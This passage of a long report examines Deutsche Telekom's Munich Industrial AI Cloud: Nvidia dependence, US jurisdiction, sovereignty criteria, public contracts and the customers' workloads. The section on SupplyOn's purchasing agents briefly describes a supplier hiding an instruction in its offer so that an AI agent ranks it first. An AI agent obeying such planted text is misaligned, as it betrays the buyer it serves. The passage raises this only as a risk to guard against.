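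Supporters of the Munich data centre can also reply that nearly everyone else in the business depends on Nvidia too, including the publicly funded supercomputer JUPITER. That is a fair answer to anyone who would rather use Amazon, but Munich still depends on an American supplier. Switching to AMD, the main alternative, wouldn't change that, because AMD is also American.

Washington could legally cut off supply through export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited exports of AI chips to most of the world. Germany was one of 18 countries and territories with almost unrestricted access, while its neighbour Poland faced limits. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it and a month before Telekom and Nvidia announced the industrial cloud. The rule would not have stopped the Munich project,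 but the same data centre in Poland might have needed American permission. German companies had no vote on which countries faced limits.

A ban on sales to Germany looks unlikely, since Nvidia wants the revenue and the US government wants its allies to use American technology. A threat to delay deliveries during a trade dispute is more plausible. Europe could make threats of its own, because the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. *Quantum leap in German AI* notes that Nvidia also relies on raw materials from China, which has restricted exports of several metals that chipmakers use.

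The German government plans to keep working with Nvidia. In autumn 2026, the two signed a joint declaration of intent to develop AI models for machines and robots and to bring industrial AI into widespread use, according to Telecompaper's *Germany cooperates with Nvidia to advance physical AI*.

### Could an American court demand the data?

The CLOUD Act is the US law that European cloud customers worry about most. Congress passed it in 2018, during a dispute over e-mails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. It requires providers subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" when they receive a valid order, wherever the data are stored. The Act does not let officials browse through servers, and investigators normally need a warrant to obtain the contents of a customer's files. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause that the files contain evidence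 of a crime.

Amazon and Microsoft clearly fall under the Act. Telekom's position is less clear, because it owns most of T-Mobile US, one of the largest American mobile operators. An American order could reach the pump manufacturer's designs in Munich only if the court has power over a company that controls the data.

American courts have power over T-Mobile US because it sells phone contracts to Americans, but it apparently doesn't control Deutsche Telekom's servers, since a subsidiary doesn't normally have access to its parent's servers. Deutsche Telekom and T-Systems do control them, so the remaining question is whether an American court would have power over those two companies.

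The US Department of Justice said in its 2019 white paper on the CLOUD Act that whether a foreign company falls under US jurisdiction depends on the nature, quantity and quality of its contacts with the United States. In an opinion for the German interior ministry that became public in December 2025, legal scholars at the University of Cologne also concluded that American orders could reach purely European companies with relevant business in the United States.

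Telekom also has a good argument on its side. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the US Supreme Court would not let plaintiffs sue the German carmaker in California over events in Argentina just because its subsidiary sold many cars in the state. By the same reasoning, T-Mobile's shops in Texas would not automatically give a judge there power over a server in Munich. *Bauman* was a civil lawsuit, though, and a court might treat a criminal investigation differently.

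An order against Telekom is therefore possible but much less certain than one against Amazon. Telekom would also have stronger grounds to resist. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order to transfer personal data is not enforceable in the EU unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. Pump designs usually contain no personal data, but the EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from unlawfully accessing non-personal data. T-Systems could tell the American investigators to ask the German authorities for help.

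Refusing could be expensive for Telekom, however. T-Mobile US brings in about two-thirds of the group's revenue and needs American regulators' approval for takeovers and radio licences. In July 2025 it told the Federal Communications Commission that it was ending its diversity programmes, while seeking the agency's approval for acquisitions. That had nothing to do with data, but it shows how much influence the US government has over Telekom's most valuable business even without the CLOUD Act.

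The most reliable protection is encryption. If the pump manufacturer encrypts its files and keeps the key, T-Systems can hand over only unreadable data. That works well for storage but not for ordinary computing, because a chip has to decrypt data before it can process it. Blackwell chips have a mode called confidential computing that keeps data encrypted until it is inside the protected part of the processor, so even the operator can't read it, although the customer then has to trust Nvidia's design instead of Telekom's staff.

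### American companies on the platform

Telekom's partners also include American software companies. Deutsche Telekom's *T-Systems and SupplyOn Bring AI to Europe's Supply Chains* lists ServiceNow, a Californian company that makes software for managing office and IT tasks, as a founding partner alongside SAP and Siemens. Four weeks after the opening, Deutsche Telekom announced that T-Systems had become a "Sovereign Partner Cloud" provider for ServiceNow in Germany.

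Under this arrangement, T-Systems sells the licences for ServiceNow's platform and runs it on T Cloud, according to Converge Digest. This gives customers some protection, because ServiceNow may have no customer data to surrender if it only writes the software. The protection would disappear if ServiceNow's support staff could log in from the United States, so a careful customer would check the contract for remote access. Customers would still depend on ServiceNow for updates.

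The same reasoning gives a worse result for Perplexity, an American company. If Perplexity runs its own search service in Munich, it controls users' questions and the answers itself. An American court could then order Perplexity to produce them, and T-Systems' ownership of the server contract would make little difference.

Telekom is also trying to reduce its dependence on American AI models. It is providing the computers for SOOFI. *Deutsche Telekom beteiligt sich an Mistral AI* reports that in November 2026 it also took a stake in Mistral, a French developer that presents itself as a European alternative to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

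### The official tests

For a long time, cloud companies could call almost anything sovereign, but public authorities have since defined the term. The European Commission published its Cloud Sovereignty Framework for its own purchases in October 2025. In November 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and its French counterpart, ANSSI, issued a joint statement on cloud sovereignty criteria, warning that growing reliance on non-European technology brings significant liabilities (ANSSI, 2025). BSI published its own catalogue, C3A, in April 2026.

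The EU framework rates how sovereign a service is, on a scale from 0 to 4, against eight objectives ranging from legal protection to the supply chain. arc42's *EU CSF*, a guide for software architects, explains that a service's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any objective, and that guidance from June 2026 extends the assessment to subcontractors and suppliers. Buyers set a minimum level and compare the offers that meet it by a weighted score.

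That rule counts against the Munich data centre. In the original framework, level 4 requires complete EU control, with no critical dependence on anyone outside the EU. The data centre would eventually fail without Nvidia, so it can't meet that requirement, however good its record on data protection. Level 3 allows non-EU parties only marginal control, while level 2 accepts important foreign dependencies as long as EU law is enforceable. Munich probably belongs at level 2 or 3, depending on how strictly the assessor treats Nvidia's software.

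Any other cloud built on Nvidia chips would face the same limit, so the framework would distinguish Munich from an American competitor mainly on law and operation, where Telekom has a real advantage. In the original scoring, the supply chain also had the largest single weight, 20%.

C3A is more detailed. It covers strategy, law, data, operation, supply chain and technology, and it assumes that a service already meets C5, BSI's catalogue of security requirements. According to cloudmagazin (2026), C5 tests whether a provider works cleanly and transparently, while C3A tests whether the customer keeps control if the relationship goes wrong. A C5 audit of T Cloud wouldn't automatically cover the Munich GPUs, because each audit applies to particular services. KPMG says that a new version of C5 will apply from June 2027, with 14 requirements for managing encryption keys instead of two, and new requirements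 for confidential computing.

Only an audit can establish which C3A criteria Munich meets, but the public facts allow some guesses.

heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign* describes a criterion that requires everyone with physical or logical access to the provider's equipment to be an EU citizen living in the EU. A stricter criterion requires them to live in Germany. Telekom's promise of "European employees" is looser than either, since a Swiss engineer in Zurich is also European. T-Systems uses large teams in Hungary and Slovakia for other work. If those teams administer the Munich data centre, it could meet the first criterion but not the second. These criteria would presumably apply to Polarise's technicians as well.

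**Disconnection.** A provider must be able to keep the service running after cutting its link to a non-European operator's cloud, and must test this at least once a year. BSI wrote this requirement largely with services such as Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud in mind. Its vice-president, Thomas Caspers, said that for years to come it would not be possible to run such services completely decoupled. This should be easier for the Munich data centre, which has no parent cloud in America, but a long period without Nvidia's updates would be a harder test.

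Another criterion is whether a provider is free of any non-EU jurisdiction. Telekom has a large American business, so it could struggle to meet this criterion under a strict reading. Polarise might meet it more easily.

C3A also calls for a daily copy of the software's source code to be kept in the EU, along with the means to build and repair the software in an emergency. T-Systems may be able to do this for its own programs, but Nvidia is unlikely to hand over CUDA's source code. An auditor would also want to look at T Cloud, whose public version Telekom launched in 2016 as Open Telekom Cloud, with technology from the Chinese company Huawei.

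arc42's *C3A* points out that customers choose the criteria that fit their own risks, so a carmaker and an intelligence agency could reach opposite conclusions about the same data centre. The catalogue isn't binding unless a law or a tender makes it so, but Caspers expects it could become the benchmark for the federal administration.

CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, thinks C3A is too weak where it matters most. According to heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework*, it objects that subcontractors, unlike the main provider, don't have to be under European control and need only have their registered main branch in the EU. An American hyperscaler's German subsidiary could therefore do most of the work as a subcontractor. Providers have to analyse the risk of foreign access once a year, but they don't have to remove it, and the analysis doesn't cover metadata such as who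 used the service and when. CISPE also says that smaller European firms can't meet the source-code rule because they can't force a global software company to open its code.

CISPE's members compete with the hyperscalers, so they benefit from rules that exclude those companies. The point about subcontractors is still strong, because a subcontractor is subject to the same law whichever company bills the customer. Luise Kranich, BSI's head of technology strategy, replied that complete self-sufficiency is neither possible nor desirable and that the aim is to keep dependencies under control. She said BSI had shown the draft to American companies to check whether it was strict enough, reasoning that it was too lenient if they said they could meet it.

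The Munich data centre is a reasonable compromise by Kranich's standard. By CISPE's standard, it does well on subcontractors, since Polarise is German, but badly on how easily customers can leave, which C3A hardly covers. For example, a manufacturer that builds a factory's digital twin in Omniverse depends on Nvidia wherever the twin runs.

The EU may turn some of this into law through its planned Cloud and AI Development Act. The Commission meant to present its proposal in May 2026. The European Parliament and the member states then have to agree on it. Until an act is in force, the most important test is what public buyers write into their contracts.

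### Two things called Deutschland-Stack

The German government's Deutschland-Stack, or Germany Stack, is a plan for the technology that federal, state and local authorities will share. A stack is a set of software layers that build on each other. At present, two cities might process building applications with separately bought programs that can't exchange data. With common interfaces and reusable components, one city could adopt the other's program. The government also wants open standards, so an authority can replace a supplier without rebuilding everything.

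Telekom and SAP's Deutschland-Stack is a product that combines T Cloud with SAP's software. The companies offer it to public institutions and security agencies, but also to private industry, which the government's programme doesn't cover. Kühn's release on the opening uses the name for the companies' product, but its glossary defines only the government's version.

The timing suggests that they wanted the association. *BMDS AI Platform* (Publications Office of the EU, 2025) shows that the federal digital ministry invited bids for a government AI platform on 22 October 2025, with a deadline of 18 November. Telekom and SAP presented their "Deutschland-Stack" in Berlin on 4 November, two weeks before the deadline, with the digital minister, Wildberger, on stage.

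They then won the larger part of the contract, which connects the product to the government's programme. Deutsche Telekom's *Telekom to Build Sovereign AI Platform for the German Federal Government* describes the platform as a key building block of the official stack. The platform's first applications include KIPITZ, an assistant that helps civil servants summarise, translate and search documents and is supposed to speed up planning procedures.

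STACKIT's *A milestone for digital sovereignty* (2026) values the project at about €250 million. According to cloudmagazin (2026), Telekom and SAP have roughly 70% of it, and the rest goes to a group made up of the IT company SVA, the software firm Codesphere and STACKIT, the cloud business of the retail company that owns Lidl. If that split is by value, Telekom and SAP's share is worth about €175 million.

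Google and the German IT company adesso, which had bid together, filed complaints against the award and later withdrew them. The federal government was both the buyer and a large shareholder in the main winner, which made its role awkward. The second contract for a competing group makes simple favouritism less likely and gives the government an alternative if Telekom performs badly.

Wildberger said that the administration would run on "infrastructure that we control ourselves". That is true only in a loose sense, because Telekom will run the platform and the state will control it through a contract. In its announcement, Telekom says only that the platform will run on its "sovereign infrastructure" and doesn't mention Munich. T Cloud has other data centres, and summarising documents needs far fewer GPUs than training a large model, so the contract doesn't prove that the government needs the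 Industrial AI Cloud.

A separate framework agreement with Telekom gives public bodies access to T Cloud, including the healthcare platform MEDI:CUS. Deutsche Telekom's *Telekom brings sovereign cloud infrastructure to German public administration* says the technical basis follows the security requirements of the government's stack. So Telekom now supplies parts of the official Deutschland-Stack and sells a product with the same name, but an authority that buys the product isn't automatically using the government's standard.

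### Did a fifth of companies leave the cloud?

Public authorities have their own reasons to want sovereign technology, but for private demand Telekom relies on Schindera's unsourced figure that around 20% of companies moved sensitive data from the cloud back to local storage. T-Systems repeated the figure in July 2026, again without a source, in an advertisement, medianet's *Souveräne KI für Europa's Unternehmen* (2026).

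The claim changed between the two versions. Schindera's "by 2024/25" does not specify when the companies started. The advertisement says they moved the data out of "global clouds" during 2024 and 2025, and gives regulation and the wish for more control as reasons alongside geopolitics. Neither version gives the country, the size of the companies or how much data they moved, so a firm that moved one payroll database might count the same as one that closed all its cloud accounts.

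The software company Flexera reported a similar number in 2025, when it found that the organisations it surveyed had moved 21% of their cloud workloads and data back to their own data centres. That is a share of computing jobs and data, not of companies, and Flexera didn't limit it to sensitive data. Telekom may have used a different survey, but if it used this one, it misdescribed the result.

Even an accurate figure would be an odd argument for the Industrial AI Cloud, and much weaker evidence of demand than paying customers. Companies that move their data to local storage have decided to keep it in their own buildings, so Telekom would still have to persuade them to send it to Munich.

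### A chip from Dresden

The government and Telekom offered a partial answer to the dependence on Nvidia when Telekom announced the expansion on 9 November 2026. Wildberger said that the Munich data centre would in future use chips from the Dresden start-up Sparxity to strengthen technological sovereignty, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. The week before, Sparxity had signed a letter of intent with T-Systems to bring its technology into the company's data centres, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M*. A letter of intent is usually not an order, and the expansion itself uses Nvidia's B300.

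Sparxity began in 2021 as SpiNNcloud, a spin-off from the Technical University of Dresden, and took its new name in October 2026. Its current chip, SpiNNaker2, grew out of the Human Brain Project, an EU research programme, and its design borrows from how brain cells communicate. The chip has many small processors that work when they have something to do, rather than a few large blocks that all calculate at once.

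The company now wants to apply this to sparse AI models. Many language models consist of "experts", parts of the network that specialise in different inputs, and use only a few of them for each token. Researchers have proposed models with millions of tiny experts, which could reduce the computation further. GPUs run these models poorly because they are fastest when multiplying large blocks of neighbouring numbers. When a model needs many small pieces of data scattered across memory, much of the GPU sits idle until the data arrives. Sparxity hopes that a chip designed to fetch and calculate only those pieces will run these models up to 44 times faster.

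That number is a target for a next-generation chip, which Evertiq's *Sparxity closes Series A, bringing total funding to $90 million* (2026) says is still being designed. The target also applies only to inference with extremely sparse models, which few industrial firms use today. A customer who wants to train a robot model or simulate a crash will still need GPUs.

Sparxity does have working hardware. It has made more than 70,000 chips in three designs, installed 12 racks and found over 30 customers. In October 2026 it installed a system worth several million dollars at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, the home of JUPITER. Those are good results for a young chip company, but Munich's first stage could power roughly 170 racks. The chip count is also less impressive than it sounds, because GlobalFoundries, which makes the chips, once described plans for a single machine in Dresden with 70,000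 of them. Either that machine turned out smaller or the other customers have bought very little.

Sparxity isn't a purely European company either. Its investors include GlobalFoundries, the venture arm of the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and the EU's EIC Fund. GlobalFoundries has a large factory in Dresden, but its headquarters are in the United States and Abu Dhabi's state investment company owns most of it. A German design made in Dresden would still give Telekom a second source of chips that doesn't depend on Nvidia or Taiwan.

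Another cloud provider, the French company Clever Cloud, may be the first to find out how useful the chips are. Silicon Saxony, the region's technology association, reports that Clever Cloud is already connecting the first systems to its infrastructure and testing them.

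## February to November 2026: what companies run in Munich

In November 2026 Telekom named seven companies that use the Industrial AI Cloud: Siemens, Daimler Truck, Agile Robots, Currenta, Wandelbots, PhysicsX and Noxtua. Bernhard, who reports the list, adds that the language model SOOFI was being trained there. The companies' work ranges from calculating airflow to searching legal texts. Telekom gave a figure for time saved only for Daimler Truck. Abolhassan said certain tests there now take less than a day instead of seven days.

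### Airflow and crashes

Siemens brought engineering simulation to Munich. It is the oldest kind of work run there, and carmakers were doing it on ordinary processors decades before anyone used GPUs for it. Siemens' Simcenter software includes programs for simulating flow, heat, vibration and strength.

The cells into which a flow program divides the air around a car are small near the body and larger further away. A detailed model may have 100 million of them. For each cell the program stores the air's pressure and its speed in three directions, and then repeats these steps:

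1. For every face between two cells, it calculates how much air passes through and how hard the air on each side pushes.
2. It adds up the results for each cell. Whatever leaves one cell enters its neighbour, so no air disappears.
3. It updates the pressure and speed in each cell and moves on to the next moment.

Small cells require short time steps, because in many methods the air must not cross much more than one cell per step. Air moving at 40 metres a second crosses a five-millimetre cell in an eighth of a millisecond. Simulating one second of driving therefore takes 8,000 steps, or 800 billion cell updates.

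GPUs suit this work because every cell needs the same arithmetic and only its neighbours' values. The calculation's speed usually depends on how fast a chip can read and write its memory. If each update moves three kilobytes, the whole calculation moves 2.4 million gigabytes. A B200 can transfer about 8,000 gigabytes a second to and from its memory, so this would take five minutes. A good server with ordinary processors transfers about 1,000 gigabytes a second and would take 40 minutes. Real programs take much longer, since they often repeat a step until all the pressures agree, but the roughly eightfold difference is a fair guide to how much faster one B200 is than such a server.

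The engineer saves less than that, because preparing the car's geometry and dividing the space into cells often still happen on ordinary processors. If the preparation takes two hours and the calculation ten, making the calculation eight times faster cuts the total from 12 hours to a little over three.

Many engineers would rather have more accuracy than more speed. Air forms eddies much smaller than a cell, and the program can only estimate their effect. Smaller cells reduce this error, but halving their width means eight times as many cells and twice as many steps, or 16 times the work. Even on a chip that is eight times faster, the simulation would take twice as long.

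Crash programs divide the metal of the car, instead of the air, into small pieces. They calculate the force on each piece, and from that its acceleration and next position. The time step can be no longer than sound takes to cross the smallest piece. For five millimetres of steel that is about a millionth of a second, so a crash lasting a tenth of a second needs 100,000 steps. The program also has to keep checking which parts have hit each other as the bonnet folds up. That irregular work suits GPUs less well, and crash programs have been slower to move to them.

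At the opening, Siemens board member Cedrik Neike said the company could "drastically reduce" its customers' simulation times in Munich, as Kühn reports. He said this was already a reality but gave no figure.

It is also unclear which carmakers have tried it. In Deutsche Telekom's release of November 2025, Siemens chief executive Roland Busch said only that customers like Mercedes-Benz and BMW "can" run such simulations there. Hacker, in *Deutsche Telekom and NVIDIA Launch Industrial AI Cloud*, changed this to say that they "will use" the cloud. Neither carmaker is on the November 2026 list, but they could still be using Simcenter in Munich as a service from Siemens, which would make Siemens Telekom's customer.

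### Simulators that learn from old simulations

PhysicsX, a London company whose founders came from Formula 1, tries to avoid most of these calculations. It trains a neural network on simulations that engineers have already run. Each example pairs a shape with its full simulation result, such as the pressure at every point on the surface. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference between the pressures it predicts and the simulated ones. After a few hundred or a few thousand examples, the network can estimate the result for a new shape in about a second, because it doesn't work through thousands of time steps.

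GPUs are useful both for producing the examples and for training the network. How much time the method saves depends on how many designs the engineers want to compare. Suppose they have 1,000 versions of a car's rear end and a full simulation of each takes three hours on one eight-GPU server:

| Step | Full simulations only | With a learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Producing 200 training examples | – | 600 hours |
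| Training the network | – | 24 hours |
| Evaluating 1,000 versions | 3,000 hours | under 1 hour |
| Fully simulating the best 10 | – | 30 hours |
| Total | 3,000 hours | about 655 hours |

The learned simulator saves almost four-fifths of the time here, and nearly all the remaining time is spent producing examples. With fewer than about 220 versions, simulating them all would be quicker. If the company already has 200 suitable simulations archived from an earlier car, the total falls to about 55 hours. Large manufacturers with big archives therefore gain the most.

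If the network's estimates of air resistance are off by 2% and the best designs differ by 1%, engineers can use it to rule out bad designs but not to pick the best one, which is why the example ends with ten full simulations. Average quantities such as total air resistance are easier to predict than local ones. A network may get the average stress in a metal bracket right but miss the peak at the corner where the bracket will crack.

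Unfamiliar shapes are a greater risk, because a network trained only on saloon cars will still produce a neat pressure map for a van, and the map may be badly wrong. Engineers can train several networks and distrust the result when their predictions differ, although the networks may all make the same mistake. The network also reproduces errors in the simulations it was trained on, unless engineers add wind tunnel measurements.

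When the data centre opened, Telekom named PhysicsX as one of two companies currently using it. PhysicsX also sells its software to other customers there. Kühn reports that its chief executive, Jacomo Corbo, called it a "linchpin part" of the cloud's software. Neither company has published a comparison of speed or accuracy from Munich.

### Twins of whole factories

A digital twin of a factory starts with drawings of the building, conveyor belts and robots, which usually come from different companies in different file formats. Nvidia's Omniverse libraries combine them into a single 3D scene and calculate how the objects move, collide and reflect light. In Munich, Siemens offers its Digital Twin Composer, which builds on Omniverse and adds engineering data and readings from the running plant. A planner can move a robot two metres in the model and see whether its arm would hit a pillar.

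Some of the most valuable questions about a factory can be answered with very little computing. If three stations on a production line take 50, 60 and 45 seconds per part, the line can make at most 60 parts an hour, because every part has to pass through the slowest station. A second machine at that station would raise the limit to 72. A laptop can simulate this, including breakdowns and queues.

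The twin needs GPUs when it has to look real, for example to produce images for training a camera that spots faulty parts. A 4K image has over eight million pixels, and the computer may trace a hundred rays of light for each one. The RTX PRO chips have dedicated circuits for this ray tracing.

Siemens said in January 2026 that PepsiCo had used Digital Twin Composer to increase throughput by 20% at an American site. No company has reported a comparable result from Munich. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung lists simulating complex production processes among the cloud's uses, but doesn't link this use to a particular factory.

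The shortage of usable factory data also delays digital twins. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *AI in Truck Production* describes Twin4Trucks, a project that Daimler Truck led at its main plant in Wörth from September 2022 to the end of 2025. It aimed to build a twin with consistent data on everything from material supply to quality checks. By the end, the basis was in place, but the areas still needed stronger data connections between them. Telekom was not among the listed partners, and Twin4Trucks is separate from the tests that Abolhassan described.

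### Teaching robots in a simulated world

Agile Robots, the other company using the data centre at its opening, needs GPUs because real robots learn slowly. A robot practising picking up a part may need many thousands of attempts, and each one takes several seconds, wears the gripper and sometimes breaks something. A GPU can simulate thousands of copies of the robot at once. Each copy tries slightly different movements, and the training program scores the results and makes the successful movements more likely. If 4,096 copies practise at normal speed, they collect about 170 days of experience in an hour.

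In 2021 researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia needed only one GPU to teach a four-legged robot a single skill, walking over uneven ground, in about 20 minutes. Agile Robots' planned foundation model is a much bigger job, because it has to learn from recorded movements, camera images and instructions for many tasks. According to Hacker, the company planned to use the cloud to produce and sort large datasets, and Omniverse to train and test models for entire fleets of robots.

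The main difficulty is that simulations never match reality exactly. On a real robot, rubber wears down, cables pull on the arm, and camera images arrive slightly late. Training can also reward movements that work only because of a mistake in the simulation. For example, if the simulated fingers can sink half a millimetre into a part, the robot may learn a grip that depends on this and then drop the real part.

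Developers reduce this gap by deliberately varying the simulation. In each attempt, they might change the friction, make the part up to 20% heavier or lighter and shift the camera by a few millimetres. A robot that copes with these variations is more likely to cope in the real factory, though it may move more cautiously than necessary. Developers then add data from real robots and test again on the actual machine. More computing power lets them try more variations, but it can't reveal an effect that nobody put into the simulation.

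Wandelbots, from Dresden, makes NOVA, software that lets engineers program different brands of robot in the same way. Each manufacturer has its own programming language, so a factory with three brands would otherwise need people who know all three. Engineers can also try out a program on a digital twin before loading it onto the robot. According to Deutsche Telekom's *Hanover Trade Fair 2026* (2026), optimising movements without programming each system individually gets machines running sooner and lowers costs.

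Little of this work involves controlling a robot from Munich. A signal from Hamburg to Munich and back travels about 1,200 kilometres, which takes six milliseconds even without delays, and a broken connection would stop the production line. A manufacturer will normally train and test a model in the data centre, then run it on a computer next to the robot.

At the Berlin launch in November 2025, a robot from Agile Robots waved from the stage and Wandelbots showed AI-powered robots at work in factories. Both companies must have developed those systems elsewhere, because the Munich data centre did not open until three months later. Neither company has published success rates for robots it has trained in Munich since the opening.

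### What did Daimler Truck test?

Abolhassan said that testing new vehicle functions at Daimler Truck now takes less than a day instead of seven. He didn't say which functions, but the wording suggests software, such as an emergency braking system, more than a crash or airflow simulation.

Manufacturers can test such software without a truck by running it on a server and feeding it recordings of real drives or simulated traffic. With a recording, engineers can check whether a new version recognises a cyclist that the old one missed. They can't see what would have happened if the truck had braked earlier, because the recording doesn't change. For that they need a simulation in which the other vehicles react. GPUs can produce the simulation's camera images and run the neural networks that interpret them.

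Test drives are easy to divide among many computers because they don't depend on each other. If each one-hour drive takes an hour to process, ten machines need seven days for 1,680 drives, and 80 machines need 21 hours. Daimler Truck's improvement might therefore come from faster chips, or from renting more of them for a short time. Telekom hasn't said what the company used before, so the figure is weak evidence of how Munich compares with another cloud.

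Development probably speeds up by much less than a factor of seven. If engineers spend eight weeks writing a function and one week testing it, cutting the test to a day shortens the whole process by about a tenth. The larger benefit may be that they can test each day's changes that evening and find mistakes while they still remember making them.

### Tenders, chemicals, contracts and drones

Several customers use the data centre for work done mostly in offices. SupplyOn runs an online network that about 140,000 companies in more than 100 countries use to handle orders, deliveries and quality checks. In June 2026 it presented AI-native Sourcing, a product whose AI processing takes place entirely in Munich, according to Deutsche Telekom.

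The product consists of AI agents, which are language models that can carry out several steps and use other programs. If a buyer needs 10,000 brackets, for example, an agent can search for suitable suppliers, read their offers, put prices and delivery times into one table and draft a recommendation. A person should check the table before signing anything, because the agent might misread a price per hundred as a price per piece. A supplier could also hide an instruction in its offer telling the agent to rank it first, and language models sometimes follow such instructions.

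The 140,000 companies are users of SupplyOn's network, and the June announcement doesn't include a figure for how many of them use the agents. Even heavy use would need few chips. If the agents handled 1,000 tenders a day and read 50,000 tokens for each, they would read about 580 tokens a second on average, which one server with eight B200s could easily handle. SupplyOn also plans agents for production planning, quality assurance, invoices and risk management.

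Currenta runs sites for chemical companies in western Germany, including the one in Leverkusen, and supplies them with steam, electricity and waste disposal. Bernhard names it as a user of the cloud but doesn't say what it does there. Obvious uses would be predicting pump failures or the next day's demand for steam. In 2019 Macquarie, which later lent money to Polarise, agreed to buy Currenta. This may be a coincidence, but Telekom may also have gained Currenta as a customer through that connection.

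Noxtua, a Berlin company, makes AI for lawyers and is building a system that can analyse more than 60 million legal documents. Systems like this usually split the documents into passages and use a small model to turn each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. When a lawyer asks a question, the system turns the question into numbers too, finds the closest passages and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer with references. This makes invented court rulings less likely, though the answer can still misstate a real one.

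Preparing 60 million documents doesn't necessarily require a supercomputer. If each has 2,000 tokens and the small model has 500 million parameters, the job takes about 120 billion billion operations. One B200 running at a realistic 40% of its 16-bit speed would finish in about a day and a half. Noxtua needs more computing power for training and for answering questions. It also has a good reason to choose a German provider, since German lawyers can be prosecuted for revealing clients' secrets.

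In November 2025 Sven Kruck, co-chief executive of Quantum Systems, a drone maker based near Munich, said that the data centre "can play a vital role" in training AI models securely, but he didn't say that his company would use it. By June 2026 Telekom was listing Quantum Systems among the companies on the platform and said it was developing and operating autonomous systems there. Bernhard's list five months later doesn't include Quantum Systems.

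Training drones to recognise objects would suit the data centre. A two-hour flight at 30 images a second produces 216,000 images, and a model needs examples from many flights, seasons and types of terrain. The finished model has to run on the drone, because an enemy can jam the radio link. T-Systems names defence as one of the four fields it built the data centre for, alongside manufacturing, the public sector and science.

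Perplexity's plan to answer German users' questions from Munich was closer to an ordinary internet service. The company's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, spoke at the Berlin launch, but Perplexity isn't on Telekom's lists of users from June and November 2026. Telekom would probably have advertised such a well-known customer, so the service may never have started in Munich.

### Keeping competitors apart

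Telekom has to stop customers in Munich from reading each other's data or slowing down each other's work, without leaving too many chips idle. If BMW and Mercedes-Benz both sent designs for unreleased cars there, for example, the files could end up in neighbouring racks.

AI clouds commonly manage their servers with Kubernetes, open-source software that starts programs, restarts them after a crash and controls what each user may do. Its central part, the control plane, receives commands and records what is running. The cheapest way to share a system is to give each customer a "namespace", a labelled area under one shared control plane. vCluster's *Kubernetes Tenant Isolation, Priced by Tier* argues that this suits only teams inside one company that already trust each other. A fault in the shared control plane can affect every customer, and customers may see details of the system that they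 shouldn't.

Giving each customer a completely separate system is safest, but it is expensive and slow to set up. vCluster Labs sells a compromise in which each customer gets its own control plane. The control plane runs as a small program on shared machines, so it takes seconds to create. For serious use, vCluster adds "Private Nodes", whole servers with their own network and storage that only one customer can use.

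The danger is real, although the company profits from making the cheaper method look unsafe. In July 2025 the security firm Wiz described a flaw in Nvidia's software for running containers, the packages in which customers usually deliver their programs. A malicious container could take control of the entire server. Nvidia had already released a patch, but anyone sharing an unpatched server with an attacker would have been exposed. An attacker would have gained much less on a server with no other customers.

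Telekom uses vCluster's technology in Munich. According to vCluster Labs' *vCluster Automates Private AI Cloud Services on Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud* (2026), the company helped Telekom put Nvidia's DSX OS into operation there in October 2026, eight months after the opening, so that any organisation can get its own private AI cloud. Neither company has said publicly how Telekom separated its customers before then, or whether every customer now has its own servers.

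The operator has to divide the network too, or one customer's server could contact another's. Netris (2025), a maker of network software, announced a joint product with vCluster that combines both kinds of separation, but it isn't known whether Telekom uses it. When a server passes from one customer to the next, the operator also has to erase its disks and its chips' memory.

Strict separation makes it harder to keep the chips busy. A small firm that needs one GPU but gets a whole server leaves seven unused. Nvidia's chips can be divided into several smaller ones with separate memory, which would let small customers share a server but would separate them less strictly. The Run:ai scheduler can also lend idle chips to another job and take them back when their owner needs them. Such lending is fairly harmless between two departments of Siemens but riskier between Siemens and a competitor.

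### Users, pilots and announcements

Telekom referred to "first customers and users" in November 2025, three months before the data centre opened. About ten companies then belonged to what it called the ecosystem. Some have since become users, while others appear only in plans. The table shows what Telekom and its partners had said publicly by November 2026.

| Company | Work connected with Munich | Latest public status | Published result |
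|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | Simulation and digital twins, also for its own customers | User, November 2026 | "Drastically" shorter simulations, no figure |
| Daimler Truck | Testing new vehicle functions | User, November 2026 | Seven days to under one |
| PhysicsX | Learned simulators | User, November 2026 | None |
| Agile Robots | Foundation model for robots | User, November 2026 | None |
| Wandelbots | Programming and testing robots | User, November 2026 | None |
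| Noxtua | Legal AI | User, November 2026 | None |
| Currenta | Not stated | User, November 2026 | None |
| SupplyOn | Purchasing agents | New product, June 2026 | None |
| EDAG | Industrial AI and robotics | User, June 2026 | None |
| Quantum Systems | Autonomous systems | User, June 2026 | None |
| Perplexity | Answering German users' questions | Plan, November 2025 | None |
| Mercedes-Benz, BMW | Vehicle simulation | Siemens named them as possible users, November 2025 | None |

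A company missing from the November 2026 list hasn't necessarily left, because Telekom presented the list as a selection. The list also doesn't distinguish a company trying out eight chips for a month from one that relies on a thousand every day. Kühn writes that customers can book anything from pilot projects to systems their production depends on, but Telekom hasn't said which customers do which. The product SupplyOn offers to its own customers comes closest to regular commercial use. Daimler Truck's tests may be another case, if its engineers now run them routinely.

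### How much of the work is industrial?

Most of the named companies make physical products or help others make them, so the name Industrial AI Cloud largely fits its customers. It may not fit how the chips are used, because the jobs differ so much in size. The 1,000 full simulations in the example above would use 24,000 chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). Training a language model on 1,000 chips for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours, as much as 30 such studies. One project like SOOFI can therefore use more chip time than many engineering firms combined.

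Telekom hasn't published how the chips are divided among industry, language models and public authorities. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung lists training language models first among the uses, ahead of robotics and production simulation, but the order may mean nothing. Some of the work is also hard to classify as industrial. SupplyOn's agents serve manufacturers, but comparing offers is the same sort of task whether the buyer needs brackets or office chairs.

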